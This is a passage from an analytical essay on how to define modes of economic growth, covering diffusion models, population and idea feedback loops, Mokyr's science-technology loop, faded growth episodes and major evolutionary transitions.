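A switch from a disconnected to a connected network would provide one. Suppose each settlement has links to c others on average, chosen at random. If c is below 1, an innovation reaches only a few settlements before it runs out of links, however many settlements there are. If c is above 1, a single connected group contains a share S of all settlements, where

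S = 1 − e^(−cS)

Doubling c from 0.9 to 1.8 raises the largest group's share of the total from negligible to 73%, so a modest rise in contact could have had a very large effect. To support this explanation, though, archaeologists would need to show that distant groups joined up at about the time growth sped up, and Hanson doesn't say when the groups joined up.

He expects another jump within about 150 years and, based on the 2022 thesis, thinks it will probably come from a faster way to spread innovations. He wonders whether new kinds of language, direct transfer of brain states or better economic incentives could provide it. The thesis also made him less sure of his older scenario of fast growth through brain emulations (computer copies of human minds), which did not depend mainly on faster diffusion. But two of the four cases behind the pattern are guesses, and he had previously guessed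 differently about both.

### Population density and the upkeep of skills

A model from archaeology shows how too little contact between groups could limit progress. People with modern anatomy appeared 160,000 to 200,000 years ago, but art, ornaments, bone tools and better hunting gear became common in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Many of these had appeared in southern Africa about 90,000 years ago and then vanished. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, argue that population density can explain this pattern without a change in mental ability.

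They start from a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. In each generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled person in their group. Most do worse than their model, but now and then someone makes a lucky mistake and does better. The average change in skill per generation is

−a + b·(0.577 + ln N)

Here a is the typical loss in copying, which is greater for more complex skills, and b measures how much learners vary. Skill accumulates only if N is greater than e^(a/b − 0.577). The group needs about 83 learners if a is five times b, and about 227 if a is six times b. A smaller group slowly loses the skill even though everyone tries to copy the most skilled member.

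Powell and his colleagues put 100 such groups into a simulated landscape, let people migrate between them, and ran the simulation for 100 generations. Skill rose with density and fell with complexity. Once there were about 50 groups, adding more made little difference, so skill depended on contact between groups rather than total population. When one half of the landscape was ten times as dense as the other, the denser half stayed more skilled throughout, even though people could cross the border. A tenfold difference in how far people migrated had a similar effect.

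They compared this with the archaeology by using Europe's population density 45,000 years ago as the threshold. Genetic data imply that Europe then had an effective population (roughly, the number of breeding adults) of about 2,900, or one person per 3,000 square kilometres. Sub-Saharan Africa would have reached the same density about 101,000 years ago, and the Middle East and North Africa about 40,000 years ago. Both dates are close to the first signs of modern behaviour in those regions.

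The fit is worse elsewhere. The predicted date for southern Asia is 52,000 years ago, but the evidence begins about 30,000 years ago. For northern and central Asia, the predicted date is 40,000 years ago and the evidence begins 22,000 years ago. The genetic data show no fall in Africa's population that would explain why the early skills disappeared, though the method could have missed one. The European population estimate, on which everything depends, could be anywhere from 280 to 16,000 people.

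In *Growth Mode Jump Example*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson welcomed the model as a concrete case of an old mode setting off a new one by reaching a certain density. He also noticed a problem for his own list of modes, which is that people clearly became better at accumulating technology, but there is no clear sign that their numbers grew faster until farming, tens of thousands of years later. If the model is right, people became much better at sharing skills while still in the foraging mode.

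The model is as much about invention as about spread. A larger N raises skill because the best of many lucky mistakes is better than the best of a few, so a larger group both produces better variants and preserves them. Baker (2015), in *Collective Learning as a Key Concept in Big History*, combines the two by defining collective learning as the ability to gain more innovation in each generation than the next one loses. A society that gains 3% and loses 2% in each generation would double its net gain by losing only 1%, without inventing anything more. Baker's examples of loss include Tasmania, where an isolated population gave up technologies its ancestors had used, and parts of western Europe after the fall of Rome.

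### Growth through copying

Economists have built models in which copying alone drives growth. In Lucas and Moll (2014), *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, each person divides their time between producing and looking for better methods. When they meet someone more productive, they adopt that person's method.

The simplest version has a fixed meeting rate m. Let S be the share of people whose productivity is above some level z. Someone below that level moves above it by meeting one of the people already there, so S grows by

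m·S·(1 − S)

per year. For a very high level, S is tiny and 1 − S is almost 1, so the share above it grows at the rate m. Lucas and Moll also assume that at high levels S is proportional to z^(−1/θ). The larger θ is, the more unequal people are, and the more there is to learn from those at the top. If S at a given level grows at the rate m, the productivity that a fixed share of people exceed must grow at the rate

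g = m·θ

Lucas and Moll use a θ of 0.5, which fits the inequality of American earnings. For growth of 2% a year, they then need a meeting rate m of 0.04, or one meeting every 25 years on average. Over 25 years, the share of people above a given high level of productivity grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. Since S is proportional to z^(−2), the productivity that a fixed share exceeds grows by the square root of that, about 1.65, which matches 2% annual growth over the same period.

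We can't learn much about history from the formula until someone measures m and θ separately. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England grew by about 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800. With the same θ, an English worker would have had a useful meeting once every 250 years. They estimate zero growth before 1600, although apprentices were plainly copying their masters. Either there were few better methods to find, or workers couldn't reach the people who had them, and diffusion was the bottleneck only in the second case.

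In this model, encouraging people to learn from one another raises growth by far too little to count as a new mode. People search too little because they ignore the benefit to those who will later copy them. In an example from *Idea Flows and Economic Growth* (Buera and Lucas 2019), correcting this raises growth from 2% to 2.7%.

Two extensions allow larger jumps. Lucas and Moll consider a case where people can't always learn from someone far ahead of them. Growth then depends on the meeting rate, θ and the chance of learning from someone almost arbitrarily more productive. If that chance rose from one in sixty to certainty, growth would speed up 60-fold with no more meetings. Shared mathematics and a shared language could raise the chance in this way, which would fit Hanson's account of industry.

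The other extension adds trade, and suits his account of farming. In Alvarez, Buera and Lucas (2013), *Idea Flows, Economic Growth, and Trade*, people learn from those they do business or compete with. Regions that trade all grow at the same long-run rate, θ times the sum of their separate learning rates, so connecting ten equal, previously isolated regions would make long-run growth ten times as fast. Further reductions in trade costs raise incomes but leave that rate unchanged. Connecting regions can therefore produce a step change in growth, but matching the roughly 240-fold step that Hanson gives for farming would require about 240 such regions.

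People do seem to copy one another in roughly the way these models require. Henrich's *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001) compares two explanations for how a new practice spreads. If people each test it for themselves, a constant fraction of those still undecided adopt it each year, so adoption is fastest at the start. If they copy one another, adoption starts slowly, speeds up as there are more users to copy, and slows again when few non-users are left. Most adoption studies find this S-shape, including the classic study of hybrid corn in two Iowa communities. But *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that the standard S-curve doesn't fit when researchers measure how intensively people use a technology, and not just how many have adopted it.

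### What happens when copying runs out

Copying cannot raise anyone above the best method in use. Suppose 1% of people have that method and m is 0.04. After about 230 years, 99% will have it, and growth will then stop. Lucas and Moll avoid this by assuming an inexhaustible stock of good ideas, which, taken literally, means somebody already knows everything anyone will ever learn.

Lucas and Moll accept that some readers will find this hard to believe, so they add an outside source of new ideas that people come across at a constant rate. As long as there is no limit to how good those ideas can be, this rate does not affect long-run growth. Even very rare discoveries are enough to sustain growth, which still depends on how often people meet. Lucas and Moll conclude that "diffusion rather than innovation is the engine for growth" in this economy.

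That conclusion depends on an infinitely large population, in which someone is always finding an arbitrarily good idea. Buera and Lucas show what happens with a finite one, in an example that the economist Chad Jones suggested to them. Let n people each find new ideas at a rate b, and let everyone copy the best idea immediately. After t years they have had about n·b·t ideas, and the best of these is proportional to (n·b·t)^θ. Productivity therefore grows at the rate

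θ / t

Even when diffusion is as fast as possible, growth fades toward zero. With a θ of 0.5, growth is 1% a year after 50 years and 0.1% after 500.

Growth can continue if people keep experimenting with the methods they have copied. Staley (2011), in *Growth and the diffusion of ideas*, gives each person's productivity random shocks from individual discovery, and finds that faster imitation still means faster growth. The economist Erzo Luttmer derived a simple formula for this kind of model, which Lucas and Moll quote:

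g = σ·√(2m)

σ measures how much individual productivity varies through experiment. If m is 0.04, growth of 2% requires a σ of about 0.07, or random changes of around 7% in a typical year.

In this version, growth responds more to experiment than to copying. Doubling σ doubles growth, but doubling the meeting rate raises it by only 41%, because faster copying also narrows the gaps between people and leaves less to copy. For growth to be 60 times as fast, people would have to vary their methods 60 times as much or meet 3,600 times as often. Lucas and Moll's original formula requires only 60 times as many meetings, because it holds inequality fixed. So the case for diffusion as the main source of growth depends largely on where differences between people come from, which the original formula doesn't explain.

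A reader of Hanson's 2022 post made much the same objection without mathematics. Natural selection needs variation, which reproduction supplies through copying errors. Culture also changes as people imitate one another imperfectly and choose what to keep. If so, Hanson's first two jumps, the ones he is surest about, were each a new way to generate innovations as much as a new way to spread them. The reader would also add a separate class of breakthroughs in coordination, such as multicellular bodies and states.

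Hanson lists sex, language, writing, and electronic computing and communication as plausible meta-innovations that did not seem to change the growth rate at the time. He suggests they may have been necessary but not sufficient. Printing belongs on the list too. We can't tell whether sex changed the growth rate, because it is older than the record of brain sizes. But writing, printing and computing show that a better way of spreading knowledge does not by itself start a new mode. Anyone who uses diffusion as a criterion has to say in advance which improvements are large enough to count.

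### Adoption lags and the rate of invention

If faster spread started the industrial mode around 1800, the time between a technique's first use and its use in most workshops should have fallen before people began inventing more. If faster invention started it, new techniques should have appeared more often, while each took about as long to spread as before.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average delay of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Both estimates come from the shape of each country's adoption curve, which flattens as a technology becomes established.

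These lags have shortened a great deal, most of all in poor countries. An earlier version of Comin and Hobijn's study, quoted by the Foresight Institute, found that a technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. But once a technology arrives, Western countries use it more intensively than others do, and Comin and Mestieri find that this gap is wider for recent technologies. In their model, the two trends together account for three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820, so a technology can arrive quickly and still do little for growth.

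The fall in lags gives a rough idea of what faster spread could add to growth. If the lag for each decade's inventions is 4.3 years shorter than for the previous decade's, a country receives ten years of inventions every 5.7 years. Technology there improves 1.75 times as fast as at the frontier, so 2% growth becomes 3.5%. This gain is large but far short of a 60-fold step, and it ends when no lag remains.

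In Comin and Mestieri's model, a shorter lag does not change long-run growth at all. With a constant lag of D years, a country's productivity is proportional to

e^(q·(t − D))

where q is the rate at which technology improves at the frontier. The growth rate is q whatever D is. If q is 2%, removing a lag of 42 years makes the country about 2.3 times as productive, after which it grows at 2% again. Lucas and Moll get a permanent effect from faster copying because the people who copy are also the ones whose methods others learn from. Comin and Mestieri take progress at the frontier as given, so copying has no effect on it.

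Adoption lags only partly test Hanson's thesis. He thinks industry began when experts learned from one another, but the lags measure how long finished technologies took to reach other countries. The technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data also all date from the last two centuries or so, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. A better test would track how techniques spread between British workshops from about 1700 and count the new techniques invented over the same years.

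The available counts give some support to both faster spread and faster invention. According to figures Hanson cites from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, scientific journals and societies doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750. Journals then doubled every 15 years, and "important" discoveries every 20. Communication among scientists therefore grew somewhat faster than discovery, but journals multiply partly because there are more discoveries to publish. The engineers Hanlon studied patented more and collaborated more than other inventors, so their rise could support either explanation.

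The period since 1820 is more informative. New technologies now reach most countries decades sooner than they did then. Yet income per person in the United States, which was at or near the frontier for much of that time, has kept growing at about 1.7% a year. If growth at the frontier rose in proportion to the speed at which technologies spread, it should have accelerated. Growth may have stayed level because ideas were also becoming harder to find, but in that case faster spread helped sustain the industrial mode, just as new inventions did.

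## A new feedback loop between output and inputs

Under the fourth criterion, a new mode of growth begins when output starts to raise an input that it did not raise before. This criterion concerns where an economy's people and resources come from, while new ways of inventing and copying change what the economy does with those it already has.

Economists call an input accumulable if it grows faster when output is higher. Machines are the standard example, because people can use some of their output to build more machines. Labour is accumulable only where extra output leads to more people.

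A loop that runs through machines alone soon weakens, because each new machine adds less output when there are no extra workers to run it. Ideas don't have this problem, since any number of people can use the same idea at once. Coefficient Giving illustrates this with an economy that copies every factory along with its workers. Output doubles without new ideas, and more than doubles if technology also improves. A loop that increases people, machines and ideas together can therefore accelerate growth.

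### People and ideas

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, describes the standard model of how people produce ideas. Its main equation can be written as

A′ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and A′ is the amount it gains per year. L is the number of people looking for new ideas, and δ is how productive each of them is. λ accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

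Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g = δ · L^λ / A^β

If L stays constant, A^β keeps rising and growth fades. If L grows at a fixed rate n, then L^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at βg. The growth rate stays constant only when these two are equal, so

g = λn / β

If technology grows faster than λn/β, ideas get harder to find faster than added researchers can offset, and growth slows back to that rate. For the whole American economy, Jones finds that β is about 3 if λ is 1, so research effort would have to grow by 3% a year to improve technology by 1% a year. The problem is much milder for computer chips. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over about fifty years, or roughly 6% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year, which puts β at about 0.2.

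The result changes if population depends on technology. Suppose people live at subsistence, and a 1% improvement in technology supports k% more of them. L is then proportional to A^k, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to

A^(λk − β)

Growth accelerates if λk is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λk is smaller. *Growth and Ideas*, an earlier survey by Jones, gives an example of acceleration. A small population takes 1,000 years to find a new idea. The idea feeds more people, and the larger population needs only 800 years to find the next one.

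Population following output is therefore not enough to make growth accelerate. In Kremer's example, k is 3, so growth would accelerate only if β were below 3, and Jones's modern estimate of β is almost exactly 3. The English wage records that Bouscasse's team used imply a k of only about 1.4, so with a β of 3, growth would have slowed down. Roodman's estimate of how strongly growth has accelerated since 10,000 BC would require a β between about 0.6 and 1.4. Perhaps the difficulty of finding new ideas rose more slowly in the past. The figures may also not be comparable, because the modern estimate is based on the number of researchers and the historical models use the whole population.

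Jones's model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* matches the historical record only if it includes both the population loop and better institutions for promoting innovation.

### When the population loop broke

From about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children even as incomes rose. Extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of increasing the population. *What Was the Industrial Revolution* describes the usual sequence, in which rising productivity first brings larger families and later smaller ones. *The Global Industrial Revolution* lists this demographic transition as a regular feature of industrialisation worldwide.

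Writing for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson argues that this is why growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating and has been roughly constant since about 1900. He thinks it about 75% likely that exponential population growth ultimately explains the steady growth in income per person. The dates match only roughly, because American income per person has grown at a steady average rate since 1820.

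If Davidson is right, the steady growth that people regard as typical of the industrial era began partly because a feedback loop broke. A criterion that counts only new loops would miss this change, which would be a serious problem. If losing a loop also counts, a new mode began around 1880, about a century after the usual date for the start of the industrial era.

The loss also allowed income per person to rise, because extra people no longer absorbed most gains in productivity, but it removed a force that had been speeding up the growth of world product. It therefore looks like the start of a new mode in data on income per person and the end of an acceleration in data on world product.

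Industry may have gained a different loop at the same time, since richer societies can afford more education and research. This loop has been important. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American growth since 1950, and that most of the rest came from more schooling, a larger share of people working in research, and better use of talent and resources.

But none of these can rise forever. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years make them about 2.7 times as productive, but their children don't inherit that gain and build on it. The share of people in research can't exceed 100%. Population is different because twice as many people can have twice as many children, at least until they run short of food or choose smaller families.

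Jones explains how growth can stay constant even when it depends on such limited sources. If a country raises its investment rate once, growth speeds up and then slows again. If it keeps raising the investment rate, growth can stay high for decades, until that rate can't go any higher. He thinks increases in schooling and research have sustained American growth the same way, so growth could slow markedly once they level off. A steady growth rate is therefore weak evidence that an economy has settled into a lasting mode.

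### Mokyr's loop between knowing why and knowing how

Mokyr thinks a different loop made industrial growth last. He shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and the prize committee sets out his argument in *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025). Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about how nature behaves, and includes theories that later turn out to be wrong. Prescriptive knowledge is about how to do things, such as smelt iron or build a pump.

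Each kind of knowledge can help the other grow. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) gives the steam engine as an example. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, and Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, which led to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. In the other direction, Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope lens of 1830 let scientists see bacteria clearly.

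Understanding why a technique works also helps people accept it. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis argued that doctors were carrying disease to their patients, but he couldn't explain how, and he left Vienna in disgrace. Doctors took up the idea after Louis Pasteur's work in the 1860s, and sanitary methods were standard by the late 1870s.

Mokyr also distinguishes macro-inventions, which are radical breakthroughs, from micro-inventions, the small improvements that make them useful. In Econlib's example of the car, the internal combustion engine needed many further inventions, such as rubber tyres, before it transformed transport. The windmill and the mechanical clock were macro-inventions too, but Mokyr argues that they did not lead to continuing improvement, because people knew too little about why they worked. Craftsmen could improve a device by trial and error for a while, but then progress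 levelled off.

On this account, earlier societies often had only half the loop. Greece and Rome made great advances in philosophy and geometry but applied little of this to farming or textiles. Medieval Europe had better ploughs, windmills and water wheels, but little theory behind them. China led Europe in technology until the fourteenth century, but then its progress slowed and its clockmaking even declined.

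A pair of equations, which are not Mokyr's own, can show when such a loop would keep growth going. Let P be propositional knowledge and Q prescriptive knowledge:

P′ = a · Q^x

Q′ = b · P^y

a and b are constants, while x and y measure how strongly each kind of knowledge responds to the other. If b is zero, techniques stop improving and understanding grows by only a fixed amount each year. If both links work, the outcome depends on x times y. Growth settles at a constant rate if the product is 1, gradually fades if it is below 1, and runs to infinity at a finite date if it is above 1. A two-way loop can therefore still run down.

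Mokyr says only that the loop "possibly diverges". He thinks science gives inventors better tools, which make discoveries that were once out of reach easy. But Jones's estimate of β for the American economy is 3, which makes the exponent 1 − β equal to −2 and suggests that past discoveries have on balance made further ones harder. Better tools may still have helped a great deal, because β measures only the net effect.

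Mokyr's loop also differs from the population loop in that it connects two kinds of knowledge and doesn't need higher output to produce more people or machines. It meets the criterion only if knowledge counts as an input that production helps create, for example when working with a machine reveals something about nature.

### Growth episodes that faded

The Academy illustrates the missing loop with Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Golden Age and seventeenth-century Sweden, which grew for a time without reaching sustained growth. Its figures come from *Seven centuries of European economic growth and decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015), which compiles output per person for six European economies. The annual rates below are calculated from that paper's totals.

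| Economy | Period of growth | Rise in output per person | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (centre and north) | 1350–1420 | 40% | 0.5% |
| Holland | 1505–1595 | 70% | 0.6% |
| Sweden | 1600–1650 | 41% | 0.7% |
| England | 1650–1700 | Over 50% | At least 0.8% |

(Fouquet and Broadberry give 0.8% a year for Italy and 1.3% for Holland, which do not match their own totals and dates.)

One problem with the Academy's examples is that their dates look too late. It places Italy's growth in the Renaissance of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but most of the growth in the table came earlier, just after the Black Death. The Dutch rise was also nearly over by 1588, the year the Academy gives for the start of the Golden Age.

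Italy's growth had little to do with invention. The plague left survivors with more land and capital each, and Italian cities profited from trade between Europe and Asia. Incomes fell again as the population recovered and trade moved to the Atlantic, and didn't return to their earlier peak for more than 400 years. Italy's gains faded partly because of the old loop, in which more output led to more people, so the missing link between science and technology can't be the whole explanation.

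Sweden grew by controlling trade in the Baltic. When it lost its position as a great power in the early eighteenth century, output per person fell by almost 30% in three decades. The loss of power and trade is the obvious candidate for the cause, since a lack of scientific understanding might explain why growth stopped but not why output fell so steeply.

Holland fits Mokyr's account best. It had skilled people, market-friendly institutions and some of the most advanced technology in Europe, yet it did not industrialise first. Mokyr argues that the Dutch people who made things had limited contact with those who studied nature, and that this contact declined. But Fouquet and Broadberry attribute Holland's sixteenth-century growth to expanding trade and a move from farming to more valuable goods. Growth from these sources can slow or stop without any change in how people handle knowledge.

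Mokyr similarly thinks that trade and better institutions in general bring diminishing returns, and that only technology might escape them. His theory can therefore explain why none of these episodes became permanent, but not why they ended when they did or why incomes then fell. Every economy before the eighteenth century lacked a strong loop, so the lack of one can't explain the differences between those economies.

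Sustained growth also depended on avoiding collapses. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the six economies spent about 8% of years in severe downturns, defined as at least three consecutive years in which output per person shrank by 1.5% or more. That share fell to 2–3% in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Long runs of fast growth became common much later than the Industrial Revolution. They made up 1–2% of years before 1800, 5% in the nineteenth century and 40% in the twentieth. Early figures fluctuate with the harvest, which makes long runs harder to detect, but the late increase suggests that whatever made fast growth reliable was still weak in 1800.

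### How much science early industry used

Many historians have doubted that science contributed much to the first factories. The Academy quotes one who wrote in 1974 that "science had little guidance to offer", and Robert Allen has defended the same view more recently. Few early inventions came directly from the discoveries of Galileo, Descartes or Newton.

To test the connection, Ralf Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected information on the careers of 759 British inventors and skilled mechanics born before 1830. More than half belonged to scientific or technical societies or published in their journals. The share was about two-thirds among engineers but only 10% in textiles, the industry most closely associated with the Industrial Revolution. About two-thirds of the people who improved existing machines had been apprentices.

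Membership of a society shows that people encountered scientific ideas, but not that those ideas improved machines. The evidence on instrument making is more direct. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda found that new machine tools used methods of exact measurement that instrument makers had developed for navigation and astronomy. With Mokyr, they compared 41 English counties and found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explained little of the difference between counties.

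These findings suggest that skilled mechanics mattered more than scientific theory at the start. Britain was not unusually devoted to the Enlightenment, and Mokyr thinks its advantage was having so many people who could build and adjust machines. He also argues that a society must be willing to accept disruption. By contrast, Danzig's city council reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned in 1579.

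Mokyr answers the sceptics mainly on timing. He thinks that the loop became strong enough to sustain growth only in the early nineteenth century, and that by about 1870 science influenced nearly every branch of industry. Cotton mills could therefore have started without much science, but progress would have slowed without it, as it had before.

This is plausible, though it depends on a claim about what would otherwise have happened. It also separates the start of the industrial mode from what made it last. English productivity was already growing in the seventeenth century, at least a century before Mokyr's loop became strong. If the loop defines the mode, that earlier growth belongs to the old mode or to a long transition.

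### Generation time

Feedback loops also differ in how long one trip around the loop takes, which Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord studies AI systems that help design their successors, but his mathematics applies to any loop that works in separate rounds.

Suppose a quantity A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to A′ = A², with time measured in years. It reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose each gain takes a year to have any effect, so that A² is added once a year. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It is still finite after any number of years, because each round adds a finite amount and any given period contains a finite number of rounds.

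Making each round more productive doesn't change this. For A to reach infinity at a finite date, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, so generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds that take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on all fit into one year, but if they take 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time has no limit. A must also grow without limit, though the gain per round can be small.

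Ord's argument therefore weakens the link between accelerating growth and infinite output. Growth of 10% one year, 20% the next and 30% the year after is accelerating, but continuing that pattern never produces an infinite value. Ronald Lee had already published a model of this kind for population and ideas in 1988. In it, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, yet output is finite at every date.

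Generation time is also different from doubling time. A loop that doubles its input every second and one that quadruples it every two seconds have the same doubling time, although the second takes twice as long to complete. In general,

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per round)

If generation time can't fall below some minimum, and each round multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, growth speeds up for a while and then settles at a faster exponential rate. Ord finds these conditions plausible for AI systems that improve their successors. If they hold, progress might follow this path before levelling off at some upper limit. Such a path would closely resemble a step from one growth mode to another.

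The human population loop can run only as fast as people can reproduce. DeLong puts the limit for well-fed preindustrial people at about 2.5% a year, with numbers doubling every generation, which implies a generation of about 28 years. Population could therefore never have followed von Foerster's curve to infinity in 2026, even if nobody had chosen to have fewer children. World population growth was already close to this limit at its peak in 1968. In Jones's equation, a population growing steadily at such a limit would also produce steady technological growth, so a steady rate could come from a loop running at full speed or from one that has broken.

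### Telling modes apart by their loops

One could extend Ord's argument by identifying each mode by the generation time of its main loop, though he does not propose this himself. The figures below use a generation of 28 years and the doubling times from Hanson's CES fit, except for industry, where they use the world economy's actual doubling time of 15 to 20 years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Growth in one human generation |
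|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | Less than 0.01% |
| Farming | 909 years | About 2% |
| Industry | 15 to 20 years | About 2.6-fold to 3.6-fold |

If the main feedback loop in both foraging and farming ran through births, generation time doesn't distinguish the two. Population growth per generation changed with farming, but farmers had children about as slowly as foragers did. A loop through crops would distinguish them, because farmers could save seed from one harvest and plant more the next, which took only about a year. It isn't clear which loop should count as the main one.

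The comparison is more useful for industry. A well-fed population could roughly double in a generation, but the industrial economy grows faster. Births alone can't produce such growth, so industry must also depend on a faster loop, such as reinvestment in machines or improvements in knowledge. Doubling times can therefore rule out a loop that is too slow, but they can't identify the right one, because a fast loop with small gains can also produce slow growth.

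The generation time of Mokyr's loop is harder to estimate. Torricelli's discovery and Papin's model engine were 64 years apart. About 30 years passed between Lister's lens and the germ theory of disease. Another 40 or so separated the first X-ray studies of crystals in the 1910s from Rosalind Franklin's use of the technique to help find the structure of DNA in 1953. These are famous successes and not a representative sample, so we can't tell from them whether the loop has become faster. To find out, historians would have to trace many discoveries from laboratory to workshop and back, including those that led nowhere.

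## Major evolutionary transitions as a model for growth modes

We can't identify the mechanism behind a growth mode from its doubling time. Biologists face a similar problem with the history of life, and some have tried to classify its largest changes without using speed. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a list of eight major evolutionary transitions, which are changes in how living things are organised or pass on information. *The evolution of information in the major transitions* (Jablonka and Lamb, 2006) sorts the eight by whether independent units joined to form a larger one.

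| Before | After | New larger unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Free replicating molecules | Molecules enclosed in simple cells | Yes |
| Separate genes | Chromosomes | Yes |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, proteins as enzymes | No |
| Cells without a nucleus | Cells with a nucleus | Yes |
| Asexual clones | Sexual populations | Partly |
| Single cells | Plants, animals and fungi | Yes |
| Solitary animals | Colonies with sterile castes | Yes |
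| Primate societies | Human societies with language | No |

In the five clear cases, things that used to reproduce independently came to reproduce only as parts of a whole. Maynard Smith gives the example of a kidney cell in *Examples of major transitions in evolution*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1997. The cell can divide for a time inside the body, but its future depends on egg and sperm cells.

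A larger unit will break up if its parts do better by competing with one another, so the theory has to explain what prevents this competition. Chromosomes are the simplest case. Separate genes compete because a gene that replicates faster crowds out the rest. Joining the genes in a single chain removes this advantage because they are all copied together.

Many transitions also brought a division of labour. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, explains why this helped early cells, in which RNA probably served as both genes and enzymes. A larger chemical alphabet would have made RNA a better enzyme but harder to copy accurately. Proteins avoided this trade-off because they did not have to replicate.

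The remaining feature is a new way of storing or passing on information. Sexual reproduction, for example, cut the chance that a parent's gene reaches a given offspring from near certainty to 50%. Language let people pass on information in words as well as in genes.

### Applying the information criterion to economic history

In Web of Stories' *Major transitions in evolution*, Maynard Smith says the transmission of information is what really matters in evolution. If we apply that criterion to people, speech, writing, printing and digital storage all have a good claim to be transitions. Writing stored words outside the brain, printing changed how people copied them, and computers changed both storage and transmission. Maynard Smith also told Web of Stories that his book left out the transition "we're now living through", the electronic revolution.

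Farming is a borderline case. Jablonka and Lamb count information as hereditary when differences in the sender produce similar differences in the receiver. Seed from a chosen wheat plant meets that test, so crops arguably store the choices of many generations of farmers, even if no farmer could describe them. But seeds had always carried genetic information, and farmers only changed how it was selected. Industry has a weaker claim, because its early techniques spread through skilled workers, drawings and print, which were all much older than industry.

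| Change | New way to store or pass on information? | Lasting rise in world growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Yes | Unknown |
| Writing | Yes | None found |
| Printing | Yes | None found |
| Digital storage | Yes | None so far |
| Farming | Only if selected seed counts | Probably |
| Industry | No | Yes |

The two criteria therefore give nearly opposite lists. Only farming and speech might belong on both, farming if selected seed counts and speech if it made forager populations grow faster. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* (Bentley and O'Brien 2012) cites estimates that language is 100,000 to 200,000 years old, though language leaves no fossils. Baker puts the human population at no more than about 10,000 after a volcanic eruption 74,000 years ago, half a million 30,000 years ago, and six million 10,000 years ago. Starting from 10,000,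 these figures imply that the population doubled about every 7,800 years in the first period and about every 5,600 years in the second. Hanson's fitted foraging mode doubles only every 224,000 years.

If the estimates are right, foragers' growth sped up about 30-fold long before farming. But the first figure is the low point of a crash, and a population can grow unusually fast as it recovers. The faster growth also began at least 26,000 years after the latest date given for language. Baker doubts that language started cumulative learning, because earlier human species were already making wooden spears and composite tools 400,000 years ago, without clear signs of complex language. He thinks language made an existing process more efficient.

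### How many information transitions there have been

Bentley and O'Brien propose three turning points in human culture, based on how people store and communicate information. They treat everything else, including farming and industry, as derivative. They call the turning points tipping points, thresholds at which a tiny disturbance irreversibly alters a system.

Their first tipping point is language, which let people store information in one another's minds. The second is storage outside the brain, which became common in western Europe about 45,000 years ago with cave art and personal ornaments. Writing, mass media and the internet all belong to this stage, so printing does not start a new one. The third is technology that can search and combine information to produce new knowledge, so that human minds no longer limit the process.

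In his remark about the electronic revolution, Maynard Smith was impressed that information now travels electronically between people and between generations, whereas Bentley and O'Brien's scheme would place much of that in the same stage as cave painting. Both judge by how information is transmitted, but they disagree about how different a new method must be to count as a new stage.

Even in biology, it is hard to limit what the criterion admits. Jablonka and Lamb add the nervous system to the list of major transitions because it carries a new kind of information between cells and made social learning possible. They had overlooked it in their earlier work because they were thinking about information passed between individuals rather than within one.

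Szathmáry's distinction between limited and unlimited inheritance could make the criterion stricter. A system of inheritance is limited if it can pass on only a few types, and unlimited if the number of possible types far exceeds the number of individuals. A set of 20 alarm calls is limited, but a language with 1,000 words has 10^30 possible ten-word strings. Even if only one in a billion makes sense, that leaves 10^21 sentences, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Under the stricter criterion, speech is the only transition in the group, because it turned a limited system into an unlimited one. Writing, printing and digital text mostly gave people better ways to keep and copy messages from a system that was already unlimited.

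Better copying can also matter a great deal without changing a growth rate. Szathmáry describes the chemist Manfred Eigen's argument that copying errors limit how much genetic information natural selection can maintain. A standard approximation for the longest sequence that can survive is

L = ln(s) / u

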